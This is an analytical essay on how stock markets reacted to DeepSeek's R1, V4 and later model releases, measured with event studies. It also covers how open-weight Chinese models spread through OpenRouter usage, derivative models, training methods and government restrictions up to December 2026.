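V4 was DeepSeek's first new base model since V3, so its release helps test whether investors ignored the 2025 releases because they were only updates. Nvidia's shares rose 4.3% on 24 April 2026, the day of the preview, but the rise alone doesn't show how investors reacted to V4, because Nvidia's price moves every day for reasons unrelated to DeepSeek. To measure a release's effect, researchers first have to remove those unrelated movements.

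### Separating one piece of news from the rest

Economists use event studies for this. They estimate the return a share would have had without the news, then subtract that from its actual return. *Investor Reaction to Financial Disclosures Across Topics* (2018), which applies the method to company filings, calls the estimate the normal return and the difference the abnormal return. In the simplest common version, the normal return depends only on the market:

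abnormal return = actual return − (alpha + beta × market return)

Alpha is the share's average return on a day when the market does not move, and is usually close to zero. Beta measures how strongly the share follows the market, so a share with a beta of 2 tends to rise 2% when the market rises 1%. Researchers estimate both from returns before the event, so that the event cannot influence the estimates.

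On 27 January 2025, Nvidia fell 17% and the S&P 500 fell 1.5%. With an assumed alpha of 0 and beta of 2, the calculation is

−17% − (0 + 2 × −1.5%) = −14%.

The market's fall therefore explains about 3 percentage points of Nvidia's loss and leaves 14 unexplained. The beta used here is a guess, but a beta of 1.5 or 2.5 would change the result by less than a point.

The larger problem is that Nvidia was a big part of the index. The Milwaukee Independent reported that most American shares rose that day and that the S&P 500 fell because a few technology giants have so much influence on it. If Nvidia made up about 7% of the index, its fall alone took 1.2 points off the index's return, and the rest of the index fell only about 0.3%. Measured against that smaller fall, Nvidia's abnormal return would be about −16%. The standard calculation treats part of the DeepSeek shock as ordinary market movement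 and so understates the shock.

Event studies of a single share also miss small effects. Suppose the unexplained part of Nvidia's daily return has a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points. A 14-point fall would be more than five standard deviations from zero and hard to mistake for chance, but a 2-point fall would be within the normal daily range. For a company worth $4 trillion, a 2-point fall is a loss of $80 billion. CNBC's report that none of the seven updates had an effect comparable to R1's rules out another crash, but smaller losses could have gone unnoticed.

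### What researchers found about R1

Researchers also have to choose which days to study, which is hard for R1 because shares fell a week after its release. A longer window can capture a slow reaction but also includes more unrelated news. Alkhairi (2026) studied 11 of the largest American technology companies over ten trading days on either side of the release, a period that included Trump's inauguration and the Stargate announcement.

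In a preliminary working paper, *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, Zhao (2025) examined whether companies that might use AI gained from R1 while AI suppliers lost, over the six trading days from 21 to 28 January. For each American company in the sample, Zhao counted mentions of generative AI in its conference calls with investors during 2023 and 2024. When calculating abnormal returns, Zhao also allowed for two other common influences on share prices, a company's size and how cheap its shares are relative to its assets.

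The 733 companies with high exposure to generative AI did about 1.2% better than those with low exposure. Zhao valued the gain at $200.4 billion, about a third of what Nvidia lost on 27 January. Zhao separately analysed the companies that develop AI models or supply the hardware, and found an average abnormal return of −4.6%.

The gain for AI users was larger among companies that were short of money or had sensitive data to protect, which stand to benefit most from a free model they can run on their own computers. Zhao found no reversal over the following month and no similar effect in the days before the release. The main weakness is the measure of exposure. The typical company never mentioned generative AI, so Zhao's "high-exposure" group includes any company that mentioned it at all.

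The study supports the view that investors expected cheaper AI to move profits from suppliers to users. It also means Nvidia's share price is an incomplete measure of R1's effect, and the same could be true of the later releases.

### The quiet updates of 2025

The R1-0528 update of 28 May ranked just behind OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, according to NBC Miami's *China's DeepSeek quietly releases upgraded R1 AI model*. One analyst said the update "came and went without a blip". But Nvidia published its quarterly results the same day, so any small effect of the update on its shares would be almost impossible to separate from the reaction to the results.

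V3.1 moved share prices in China in August. DeepSeek said in an online comment that it had designed UE8M0, a number format used in the model, for the next generation of Chinese chips, which would be out soon. The model's 8-bit weights cover only a narrow range, so each group of them is multiplied by a shared scaling factor. UE8M0 restricts that factor to powers of two, which are easy for a chip to apply.

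Investors took this as a sign that DeepSeek would run its models on domestic hardware. The next day, 22 August, shares in the Chinese chip designer Cambricon rose by their daily limit of 20%. News reports that Nvidia had asked suppliers to stop work on the H20 may also have contributed to the rise.

Nvidia's shares also held up when DeepSeek cut prices with the release of V3.2-Exp on 29 September, and the company's value passed $4.5 trillion the next day. CNBC counted V3.2, which followed in December, among the releases that had left markets calm.

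Sen (2026), in *Nvidia stock crashes 9% in worst fall since DeepSeek shock*, reported that Nvidia's shares fell 9.26% in one day in November 2026, their sharpest one-day fall since January 2025. None of the DeepSeek releases in between, including V4, can therefore have caused a larger one-day fall, either immediately or after a delay like R1's.

### V4 as a test

DeepSeek released the V4 preview in two sizes. According to DeepSeek's announcement, as quoted by the Turkish news site Harici, V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active for each token, and V4-Flash has 284 billion, 13 billion of them active. V4-Pro has 2.4 times as many parameters as V3 but uses only 1.3 times as many for each token. It can handle a million tokens of text at once, about eight times as many as V3.2.

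Gordon (2026), in *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices*, reported that V4-Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $30 and Anthropic $25. V4-Flash cost $0.28. V4-Pro was still about eight times as expensive as V3.2, which had cost $0.42. The price gap with OpenAI had also narrowed, since R1 had cost about one twenty-seventh as much as o1-preview, and V4-Pro's price was about one ninth of OpenAI's in April 2026.

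V4 was also less impressive for its time than R1 had been. In its technical report, DeepSeek placed V4 slightly behind GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and estimated that it trailed the best models by three to six months. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 the same week. Reuters reporter Baptista wrote that Artificial Analysis found a significant improvement over DeepSeek's earlier models but ranked V4-Pro among the leading open-weight models rather than clearly ahead of them.

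The preview came out before American markets opened on Friday, 24 April. That day the S&P 500 rose 0.8% and the Nasdaq Composite 1.6%, both to record highs, and Nvidia gained 4.32%, according to Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update*. With the same assumed beta of 2, the S&P 500's rise accounts for 1.6 points of Nvidia's gain, leaving an abnormal return of about +2.7%.

V4 does not explain that. Intel had reported much better results than analysts expected, and its shares rose 23.6%, their best day since 1987. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said the next wave of AI was increasing demand for the company's chips (Choe, 2026, *Intel’s blowout quarter just sparked its best day since 1987*). This was good news for other chipmakers too, and the Philadelphia semiconductor index gained 4.3%. Measured against that index, Nvidia's abnormal return was close to zero.

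Chip shares did unusually well on the day of the V4 preview. The chip index had risen 38.6% since the end of March, an average of about 1.9% per trading day, and it gained more than twice that average that day. A comparison with the index would hide any damage that V4 did to the whole sector, but Intel's results more than made up for any such damage.

V4 gave investors a second reason to sell Nvidia, because it ran on Huawei's chips from its first day. A week earlier, Jensen Huang had told Dwarkesh Patel in an interview that it would be "a horrible outcome" for the United States if DeepSeek's models came out on Huawei first. Nvidia's investors apparently did not share his alarm, or had already accounted for the company's shrinking business in China.

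R1's effect on share prices took a week to appear, so one calm Friday could not rule out a delayed reaction. Baptista reported that shares in South Korea and Taiwan, two centres of chipmaking, reached new highs the following Monday. The later record of Nvidia's one-day falls also shows no crash on the scale of January 2025.

The market's response to V4 is therefore strong evidence against the claim that investors were only waiting for a new base model. It is weaker evidence about how they would react if DeepSeek again matched one of the best American models at a small fraction of its price, as it had with R1, because V4 did not match the best models of its time.

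### The response in China

Chinese chip shares rose sharply in Hong Kong on the day of the V4 preview. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corp. (SMIC), which makes Huawei's Ascend processors, rose 10%, and Hua Hong Semiconductor rose 15%, according to RTHK's *HK stocks edge higher, buoyed by DeepSeek* (2026). The Hang Seng Index gained only 0.2%, so the wider market's rise explains little of those gains. On the mainland, a semiconductor index rose only 1.8%, while the Shanghai Composite fell 0.3%.

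The rally continued on Monday, when Hong Kong's semiconductor index rose more than 5%. Dolphin Research's *DeepSeek-V4 open-sourced, igniting the AI compute supply chain* (2026) attributed the rise to V4 and to investors moving money into domestic chip suppliers. Investors now expected a DeepSeek model to increase Chinese manufacturers' chip sales, whereas in January 2025 they had expected one to reduce chip sales.

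Shares in two of DeepSeek's Chinese competitors, MiniMax and Zhipu (which trades in Hong Kong as Knowledge Atlas), fell by more than 9% on the day of the V4 preview. JPMorgan analysts thought this was an overreaction, according to Wallstreetcn's *DeepSeek 'Shocks' Knowledge Atlas and MINIMAX-W* (2026). They argued that V4 had shown Ascend chips could run a very large model, which would eventually lower costs for all Chinese AI companies. Investors seem to have focused on the more immediate problem of a cheap new competitor.

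MiniMax and Zhipu, DeepSeek's closest Chinese competitors, did not list their shares until January 2026, so investors had no direct way to bet against them when DeepSeek released R1 and the seven updates of 2025. Some of the calm that CNBC described may therefore reflect which companies were listed rather than a lack of interest in DeepSeek's work.

Chinese investors reacted again when DeepSeek published its software for running models on Ascend chips. On 2 December 2026, the day after the announcement, shares in four companies linked to Huawei's computing business rose by the daily limit, Chu reported in the state-owned Global Times. Two of them had hit that limit for the fifth trading day in a row. Those two began rising before the announcement, so DeepSeek cannot have started their rise, but the announcement may have prolonged it and lifted the other two companies' shares.

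Share prices can therefore react sharply in Hong Kong or Shanghai while barely moving in New York. American investors mainly wanted to know whether Nvidia's customers would keep buying. DeepSeek's later releases gave them little evidence about that, but gave Chinese investors a good deal of evidence about which companies might supply DeepSeek.

### The final V4 models and Kimi K3

DeepSeek replaced its preview of V4-Flash on 31 July and its preview of V4-Pro on 13 August. AsiaOne reported that several independent tests confirmed the new Flash model was better than the Pro preview. But when DeepSeek released the final V4-Pro, it raised API prices for both models and introduced higher charges at peak times. The price increases gave investors no new reason to fear that AI was becoming too cheap.

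V4.1-Flash followed on 17 October, a Saturday, when stock markets were closed. DeepSeek said the model was faster, did better on benchmarks and wrote shorter answers than the previous version (Bloomberg, *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner*, 2026).

The Chinese release that most resembled R1 in its effect on markets came from Moonshot. It introduced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026, and American technology shares fell. Muñoz-Gallego (2026), in *Otro “momento DeepSeek” puede estar cocinándose y el Nasdaq ya lo descuenta*, wrote that K3 had revived doubts about spending on AI and pushed chip shares into a bear market. (The title means roughly "Another 'DeepSeek moment' may be brewing, and the Nasdaq is already pricing it in".)

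Marco Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, compared the two episodes in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). He found almost identical falls in the main American indices but very different losses at individual companies. The table adds V4. The figures for K3 are Taboga's, and those for V4 come from Gordon and Briefing.com. The abnormal returns assume an alpha of 0 and a beta of 2, as before.

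| | R1 | V4 preview | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading days measured | 27 January 2025 | 24 April 2026 | 16–17 July 2026 |
| Price per million output tokens | $2.19 | $3.48 (Pro) | $15.00 |
| OpenAI's price at the time | $60 | $30 | $30 |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | +0.8% | −1.5% |
| Philadelphia semiconductor index | −9.2% | +4.3% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | +4.3% | −4.6% |
| Nvidia, abnormal return | −14.0% | +2.7% | −1.6% |
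| MiniMax | not listed | down over 9% | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | not listed | down over 9% | −35.1% |

After allowing for the market, Nvidia lost only 1.6% over two days in July, well within its normal variation. Zhipu and MiniMax, which sold models similar to Moonshot's, lost the most. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also develop AI models, but they have other large businesses, and their shares moved by less than 4%. Taboga concluded that R1 had changed investors' view of how much computing AI needs, while K3 showed them there was another good supplier at roughly the existing price.

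This reading of the pattern is sensible, though Taboga stressed that the returns were unadjusted and did not prove that either model caused the falls. In July 2026, companies were reporting results, the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again, and investors were already selling chip shares. A bear market usually means a fall of at least 20% from a recent peak. If the chip index had just entered a bear market after losing 5.8% in two days, it was already about 15% below its peak when K3 came out.

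K3 still helps explain DeepSeek's quiet year. Investors could still react strongly to a new Chinese model, but by then they saw it mainly as a threat to other Chinese laboratories.

### Whether investors could be surprised twice

Most analysts who commented on V4 thought the surprise had worn off. Alfredo Montufar-Helu of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors told Baptista that the "wow factor" had come a year earlier and was "already priced in". Lian Jye Su, chief analyst at the research firm Omdia, said share prices now reflected an expectation that new competitors would emerge.

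Suppose Nvidia's shares are worth $120 if good AI models stay expensive to build and $100 if cheap ones become common. Investors who see a 10% chance of cheap models will pay $118. If a release convinces them that cheap models are certain, the price falls 15%. Investors who already see a 90% chance will pay only $102, so the same release lowers the price by 2%. A later release can therefore be as good as the first but have less than a seventh of the effect on the share price.

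This explanation fits the timing better than the others. The market's response was already muted in spring 2025, when DeepSeek released V3-0324 and R1-0528. The explanation also fits K3, because a Chinese model near the top of the rankings at $15 per million tokens was different news from a cheap one. But it is easy to call any event "priced in" if it leaves share prices unchanged, and nobody can directly observe how likely investors thought the event was.

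Confidence in AI spending may also have protected Nvidia's shares. On the day of the V4 preview, Jed Ellerbroek, a portfolio manager at Argent Capital Management, said that doubts about the return on big technology companies' AI spending were "fading real fast", and that this was lifting chip shares. Reuters' *S&P 500, Nasdaq close at records on tech lift* (2026) quoted him and reported that technology shares shrugged off DeepSeek's new model.

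Ellerbroek's comment is useful because he was explaining the rise in chip shares rather than defending an old forecast about DeepSeek. It suggests that doubts about AI spending lasted until recently, more than a year after R1, and Muñoz-Gallego's report suggests that they returned within three months. Steady confidence in spending therefore cannot explain the muted response to DeepSeek's releases over the whole period. Investors could be nervous about AI budgets without seeing DeepSeek as the reason.

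### Whether American models reassured investors

CNBC's last explanation was that strong American models, such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, had calmed investors. These models made the spending on compute look sensible and made it less likely that a Chinese competitor would take the American companies' customers.

The argument fits the dates of only some of the updates. V3-0324 and R1-0528 came out before GPT-5, the earliest of the three American models, and only the two December models came out after all three. The argument is stronger if earlier American models are included. OpenAI had released o3 and o4-mini in April, so by the time R1-0528 appeared, investors could already see that DeepSeek was still slightly behind.

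Some evidence suggests that major releases do help AI shares. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) examines 29 releases by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. Over the three trading days around a release, shares with high exposure to AI outperformed shares with low exposure by an average of about 1.1 percentage points, after adjusting for the market. For releases by other developers, the difference was 0.3 points.

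The result fits CNBC's explanation but does not test it directly, because the sample mixes American models with DeepSeek's. A gain in the days around an American release does not show that investors later cared less about a Chinese one. American successes are also not always good for Nvidia. Google trained Gemini 3 on its own chips, so the model was evidence that compute still mattered, but also that a company could get that compute without buying from Nvidia.

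The share price reaction to Moonshot's K3 is harder to reconcile with the argument. When K3 was released, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol both ranked above it on Artificial Analysis's main index, so the American lead was clear. But Alphabet still fell 6.5% over the two days and Meta fell 5.2%. The war and the wider selloff in chip shares may account for much of this.

A few days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook K3 to lead the index. Some commentators speculated that American laboratories hold back finished models for such moments, though Taboga found no public evidence of this. Even if they don't, such quick responses give investors a reason to treat a Chinese model's high ranking as temporary. Investors had no such example when they sold Nvidia in January 2025.

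## What DeepSeek changed outside the stock market

R1 could have mattered a great deal to the people who build and use AI even if Nvidia's investors overreacted to it. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the response a "massive overreaction", but he was mainly talking about the panic, and Nvidia's later sales support his view as far as the share price goes. The model-sharing site Hugging Face argues that R1 permanently changed how developers build and share models.

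### The disagreement over R1

Hassabis had played down DeepSeek's work from the start. Fortune (2025) reported in February that he considered Google's Gemini more efficient for its cost and that he thought DeepSeek seemed to have distilled some Western models, though he offered no specifics.

The best argument for his position is that R1 repeated what other laboratories had already done. OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o1 on 12 September 2024 and released the full version on 5 December, and Google had a cheap reasoning model a month before R1. Open-weight models had also nearly caught up with ordinary American models by then. On SemiAnalysis's composite of benchmarks, DeepSeek's V3 scored 94.1 in December 2024, against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

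However, Hassabis did not think DeepSeek was weak. In January 2026 he told CNBC that Chinese models were only months behind Western ones, according to *Google DeepMind CEO claims China trails Western AI by only months* (Gülen, 2026).

Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* (2026) makes the opposite case, arguing that R1 mattered less for its test scores than for lowering three barriers. DeepSeek published its training method, so other teams could add reasoning to their own models. The MIT licence let companies put R1 straight into their products. Chinese developers also moved from asking whether they could compete to asking how to do it well. This last change is hard to measure, and Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models, but the first two should have had visible effects on what people used and built.

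### Use on OpenRouter

The most detailed public usage figures come from OpenRouter, which records which model each customer chooses and how many tokens it processes. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed this data for OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Between November 2024 and November 2025, customers ran 14.37 trillion tokens through DeepSeek's models, more than through any other developer's open-weight models. Alibaba's Qwen came second with 5.59 trillion.

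Markets ignored V3-0324, DeepSeek's March 2025 update, but Aubakirova and colleagues list it among the cheap models that customers used very heavily.

DeepSeek's lead shrank during the year. At first, V3 and R1 together handled more than half of the tokens that went through open-weight models. By late 2025 no single model had more than about a quarter, because Qwen, MiniMax, Moonshot and OpenAI had attracted customers. Some DeepSeek customers left and came back a few months later. Aubakirova and colleagues think they had tried the alternatives and found that DeepSeek suited their work better.

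OpenRouter's data cover only part of the market. They exclude requests that customers send directly to a developer or a cloud company, models that companies run on their own machines, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek's own app. OpenRouter's customers can change models easily, so they are probably more sensitive to price than a large company with a long contract. They also use models in unusual ways. Role-play and storytelling made up about half of the use of open-weight models, though only a third of the use of Chinese ones.

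Token counts are also a poor measure of spending. Customers ran about twice as many tokens through Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as through V3-0324. They paid an average of $1.96 per million tokens for the Claude model and $0.39 for V3-0324, so they spent roughly ten times as much on Claude.

### The rankings of 2026

DeepSeek regained its lead in 2026 with small, cheap models. V4-Flash ranked first on OpenRouter in the week to 2 August, with 7.22 trillion tokens, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek V4 Flash tops OpenRouter weekly ranking with 7.22 trillion tokens* (2026). DeepSeek released a successor, V4.1-Flash, in September and updated it on 17 October.

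In the week to 29 November, the October version processed 100 trillion tokens, a record for the platform and almost 40% of the platform's total that week (Liu, 2026, *DeepSeek刷新纪录！中国大模型周调用量是海外模型9倍*, roughly "DeepSeek breaks the record! Chinese models' weekly use is nine times that of foreign models"). That was about seven times as many tokens as all of DeepSeek's models had processed between November 2024 and November 2025.

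The "nine times" in the headline compares only models in the top ten, where seven Chinese models processed 166 trillion tokens and three American models processed 18 trillion. Models outside the top ten processed another 68 trillion. Even if those were all American, Chinese models would lead on OpenRouter by about two to one. Chinese open-weight models had averaged 13% of weekly tokens in the year to November 2025, and the seven in the top ten later had 66%.

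Nobody has a comparable figure for the whole world. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) cautions against reading OpenRouter's rankings as global market share, for the same reasons that applied in 2025.

Agents explain some of the growth. An agent working on a large program sends much of the same text to the model at every step, and OpenRouter counts it each time. DeepSeek designed V4.1-Flash for this kind of work and charges very little for repeated text. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026) lists off-peak prices per million tokens of $0.003 for cached input, $0.15 for other input and $0.60 for output. Peak prices are double.

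At those prices, even 100 trillion tokens bring in little money. Input made up about 94% of the tokens in an average OpenRouter request in late 2025. If that still holds, and if caching covers 90% of the input, the week's bill would be:

| Type of token | Trillions | Off-peak price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 84.6 | $0.003 | $0.25 million |
| Other input | 9.4 | $0.15 | $1.41 million |
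| Output | 6.0 | $0.60 | $3.60 million |
| Total | 100 | – | $5.26 million |

The bill would be about $10.5 million if customers paid peak prices throughout. Some of that money may go to other companies, since anyone can host the model.

OpenRouter's spending figures show the same weakness. Coding is one of the platform's largest markets, at 16.2% of all spending. Claude Opus 5.5 received 22% of that spending, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 10.1% and DeepSeek's model 5.2%, according to Liu (2026), *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周* (roughly, "Chinese models lead in use for a 30th week! DeepSeek tops the list for five weeks"). The same DeepSeek model handled 31% of the platform's tokens in the week to 22 November.

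### Downloads and derivative models

Downloads reflect some of the use that OpenRouter doesn't record, since a company has to download a model before running it on its own machines. By this measure, Alibaba is far ahead of DeepSeek. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) counted more than 750 million downloads of Alibaba's small Qwen2.5 models in 2025. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from Hugging Face over the year to March 2026, according to the site's own review (Hugging Face, 2026).

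Developers also adapt Qwen much more often. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) counts the models that developers have built from each family:

| Family | Tokens on OpenRouter, November 2024 to November 2025 | Derivative models on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 14.37 trillion | 6,000 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 5.59 trillion | 113,000 |
| Llama (Meta) | 3.96 trillion | 27,000 |

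Size accounts for much of the difference. At one byte per parameter, V3 and R1 each take up 671 gigabytes of memory, more than eight H800 chips can hold. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters fits on a good gaming graphics card. People therefore tend to rent DeepSeek's models from hosting companies, and to download and modify Qwen's.

Automated systems may download the same small model repeatedly, so 750 million downloads could come from far fewer users. The derivative counts, meanwhile, understate R1's influence. When DeepSeek released R1, it published six smaller models that it had made by training Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers. A developer who adapts one of these is using DeepSeek's work as well as Qwen or Llama.

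### How R1's training method spread

OpenAI had shown with o1 that reasoning models worked, but it hid the model's full reasoning and published little about the training. DeepSeek's paper on R1 gave other laboratories a method they could copy.

DeepSeek set its model problems whose answers a computer could check, such as mathematics questions. The model wrote a group of answers to each problem, and each answer received a reward. In the simplest case, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training program then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

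advantage = (reward − group's average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If one of four answers is correct, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. The program adjusts the model's weights to make the correct answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely, and repeats this with many other problems. Nobody has to write out reasoning for the model to imitate. A common alternative trains a second model, often as large as the first, to estimate how good an answer will be. Comparing answers within a group makes the second model unnecessary.

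Hugging Face started a project called Open-R1 within days of R1's release, to reproduce the data and code that DeepSeek had kept private. Without repeating R1's own training, other teams could train a smaller model on its answers, as DeepSeek had done with Qwen and Llama.

Reasoning models would have spread without R1, though probably more slowly. Alibaba had released the weights of a preview reasoning model, QwQ, in November 2024, and Moonshot described a similar training approach for its k1.5 model the same week R1 came out. But DeepSeek was not simply copying OpenAI, since it had published the group comparison in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI previewed o1.

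### Open releases by Chinese rivals

Chinese companies published far more models after R1. Baidu went from no releases on Hugging Face in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025, while ByteDance and Tencent increased their releases eight- or ninefold. These figures count uploads of every kind and are a poor measure of quality, but Moonshot and Zhipu also published strong base models in the summer of 2025.

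Baidu's change of course is the best evidence that R1 caused some of the shift toward open models. Its chief executive had argued publicly against them, but the company reversed its position within months of R1's success. Tencent first put DeepSeek's models into its consumer products, then stepped up its own releases from May. Alibaba is much weaker evidence because it had been publishing Qwen models since 2023.

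Companies also had reasons to publish their models' weights that had nothing to do with DeepSeek's example. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after introducing Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it had run out of computing capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, explains that publishing the weights lets other organisations run the model on their own hardware. Chinese companies were short of chips regardless of R1, and this approach can help them reach many more users, although they earn less from them.

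DeepSeek's influence is clearest when a developer used its actual weights. In November 2025, the American startup Deep Cogito released Cogito v2.1, which it had made by fine-tuning DeepSeek's V3. Hugging Face describes Cogito v2.1 as the leading American open-weight model of the time.

### OpenAI's gpt-oss and the price cuts

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. R1 probably influenced the decision. On 31 January 2025, eleven days after R1 came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that the company had been on the wrong side of history over open models and needed a different strategy. He added that this was not its highest priority, and OpenAI took another six months to release the models. By then Meta, Alibaba and others were also giving away good models.

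The American Truly Open Models project, which campaigns for more open-weight development in the United States, cites DeepSeek and the momentum of Chinese models as a reason for its work.

R1's effect on prices is harder to isolate because prices were already falling quickly. OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January 2025 at $4.40 per million output tokens, 93% less than o1. OpenAI had announced o3-mini in December, before R1 came out, and a smaller model should have cost less anyway, so the low price may not have been a response to R1, though it looked like one. DeepSeek influenced prices most clearly in China, where its V2 model set off a price war in May 2024.

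The American price cuts of summer 2026 are more closely linked to Chinese competition, since OpenAI's customers were openly looking for cheaper models. By then, they could choose among several Chinese developers. R1 had helped create that competition, but customers were comparing prices for newer models.

Low prices alone do not win customers. Aubakirova and colleagues found that across all the models on OpenRouter in 2025, a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. Some of the cheapest models had hardly any users. This suggests that DeepSeek's models had to be good as well as cheap, although the comparison mixes good models with bad ones and so does not measure what would happen if one developer cut its price.

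### Government restrictions

Several governments restricted DeepSeek within weeks of R1's release. Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data at the end of January 2025, and Australia banned its products from government devices in February. South Korea suspended new downloads of the app for about two months. Officials were mainly worried about personal data going to servers in China.

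A company can avoid that risk by running the published weights on its own servers, and some large American companies do this with Chinese models. Airbnb runs modified Qwen models on servers in the United States, and DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Both companies said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing. Their use would therefore not show up in any developer's revenue or in OpenRouter's counts.

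These examples come from an investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China. Their joint report, published on 20 November 2026, compared Chinese AI models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months.

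The committees also gave security reasons, citing public reports that an attacker had used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model to break into South Korean banks and other financial institutions in the autumn of 2026. Restricting the app would not have prevented this, because DeepSeek cannot withdraw weights that people have already downloaded.

The report recommends barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). It also calls for an American programme to develop open-weight models. These are only recommendations, so companies such as Airbnb could carry on as before. But a business that hopes to win government contracts now has a reason to avoid DeepSeek, even if it runs the model entirely in the United States.

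### Open-weight models in December 2026

DeepSeek no longer has the most capable open-weight model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates that the leader on 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models.

Raschka used an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis designed to compare models over long periods. For each open-weight model, he found the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high, then counted the days between the two releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. By 3 December, 93 days had passed since Fable 5.1's release, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

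| Open-weight model | Developer | Weights published | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 |
| R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | 175 |

R1's 130-day lag is exactly the time between OpenAI's preview of o1 and R1's release. On this index, R1 was further behind at its release than Llama 3.1 had been at its own release six months earlier. R1's open weights and low price set it apart from o1.

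Other methods give different gaps. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests may be more reliable. In that analysis, the gap was smallest around R1's release, which contradicts Raschka's figures and supports those who were impressed at the time.

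Kimi's position also slipped quickly. When Moonshot introduced K3.1 Pro on 23 October, only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher on Artificial Analysis's main index (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). By 30 November it was 11th, behind only non-Chinese models and still ahead of every DeepSeek model. Kimi costs $10 per million output tokens, about 17 times the off-peak price of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which OpenRouter customers used far more.
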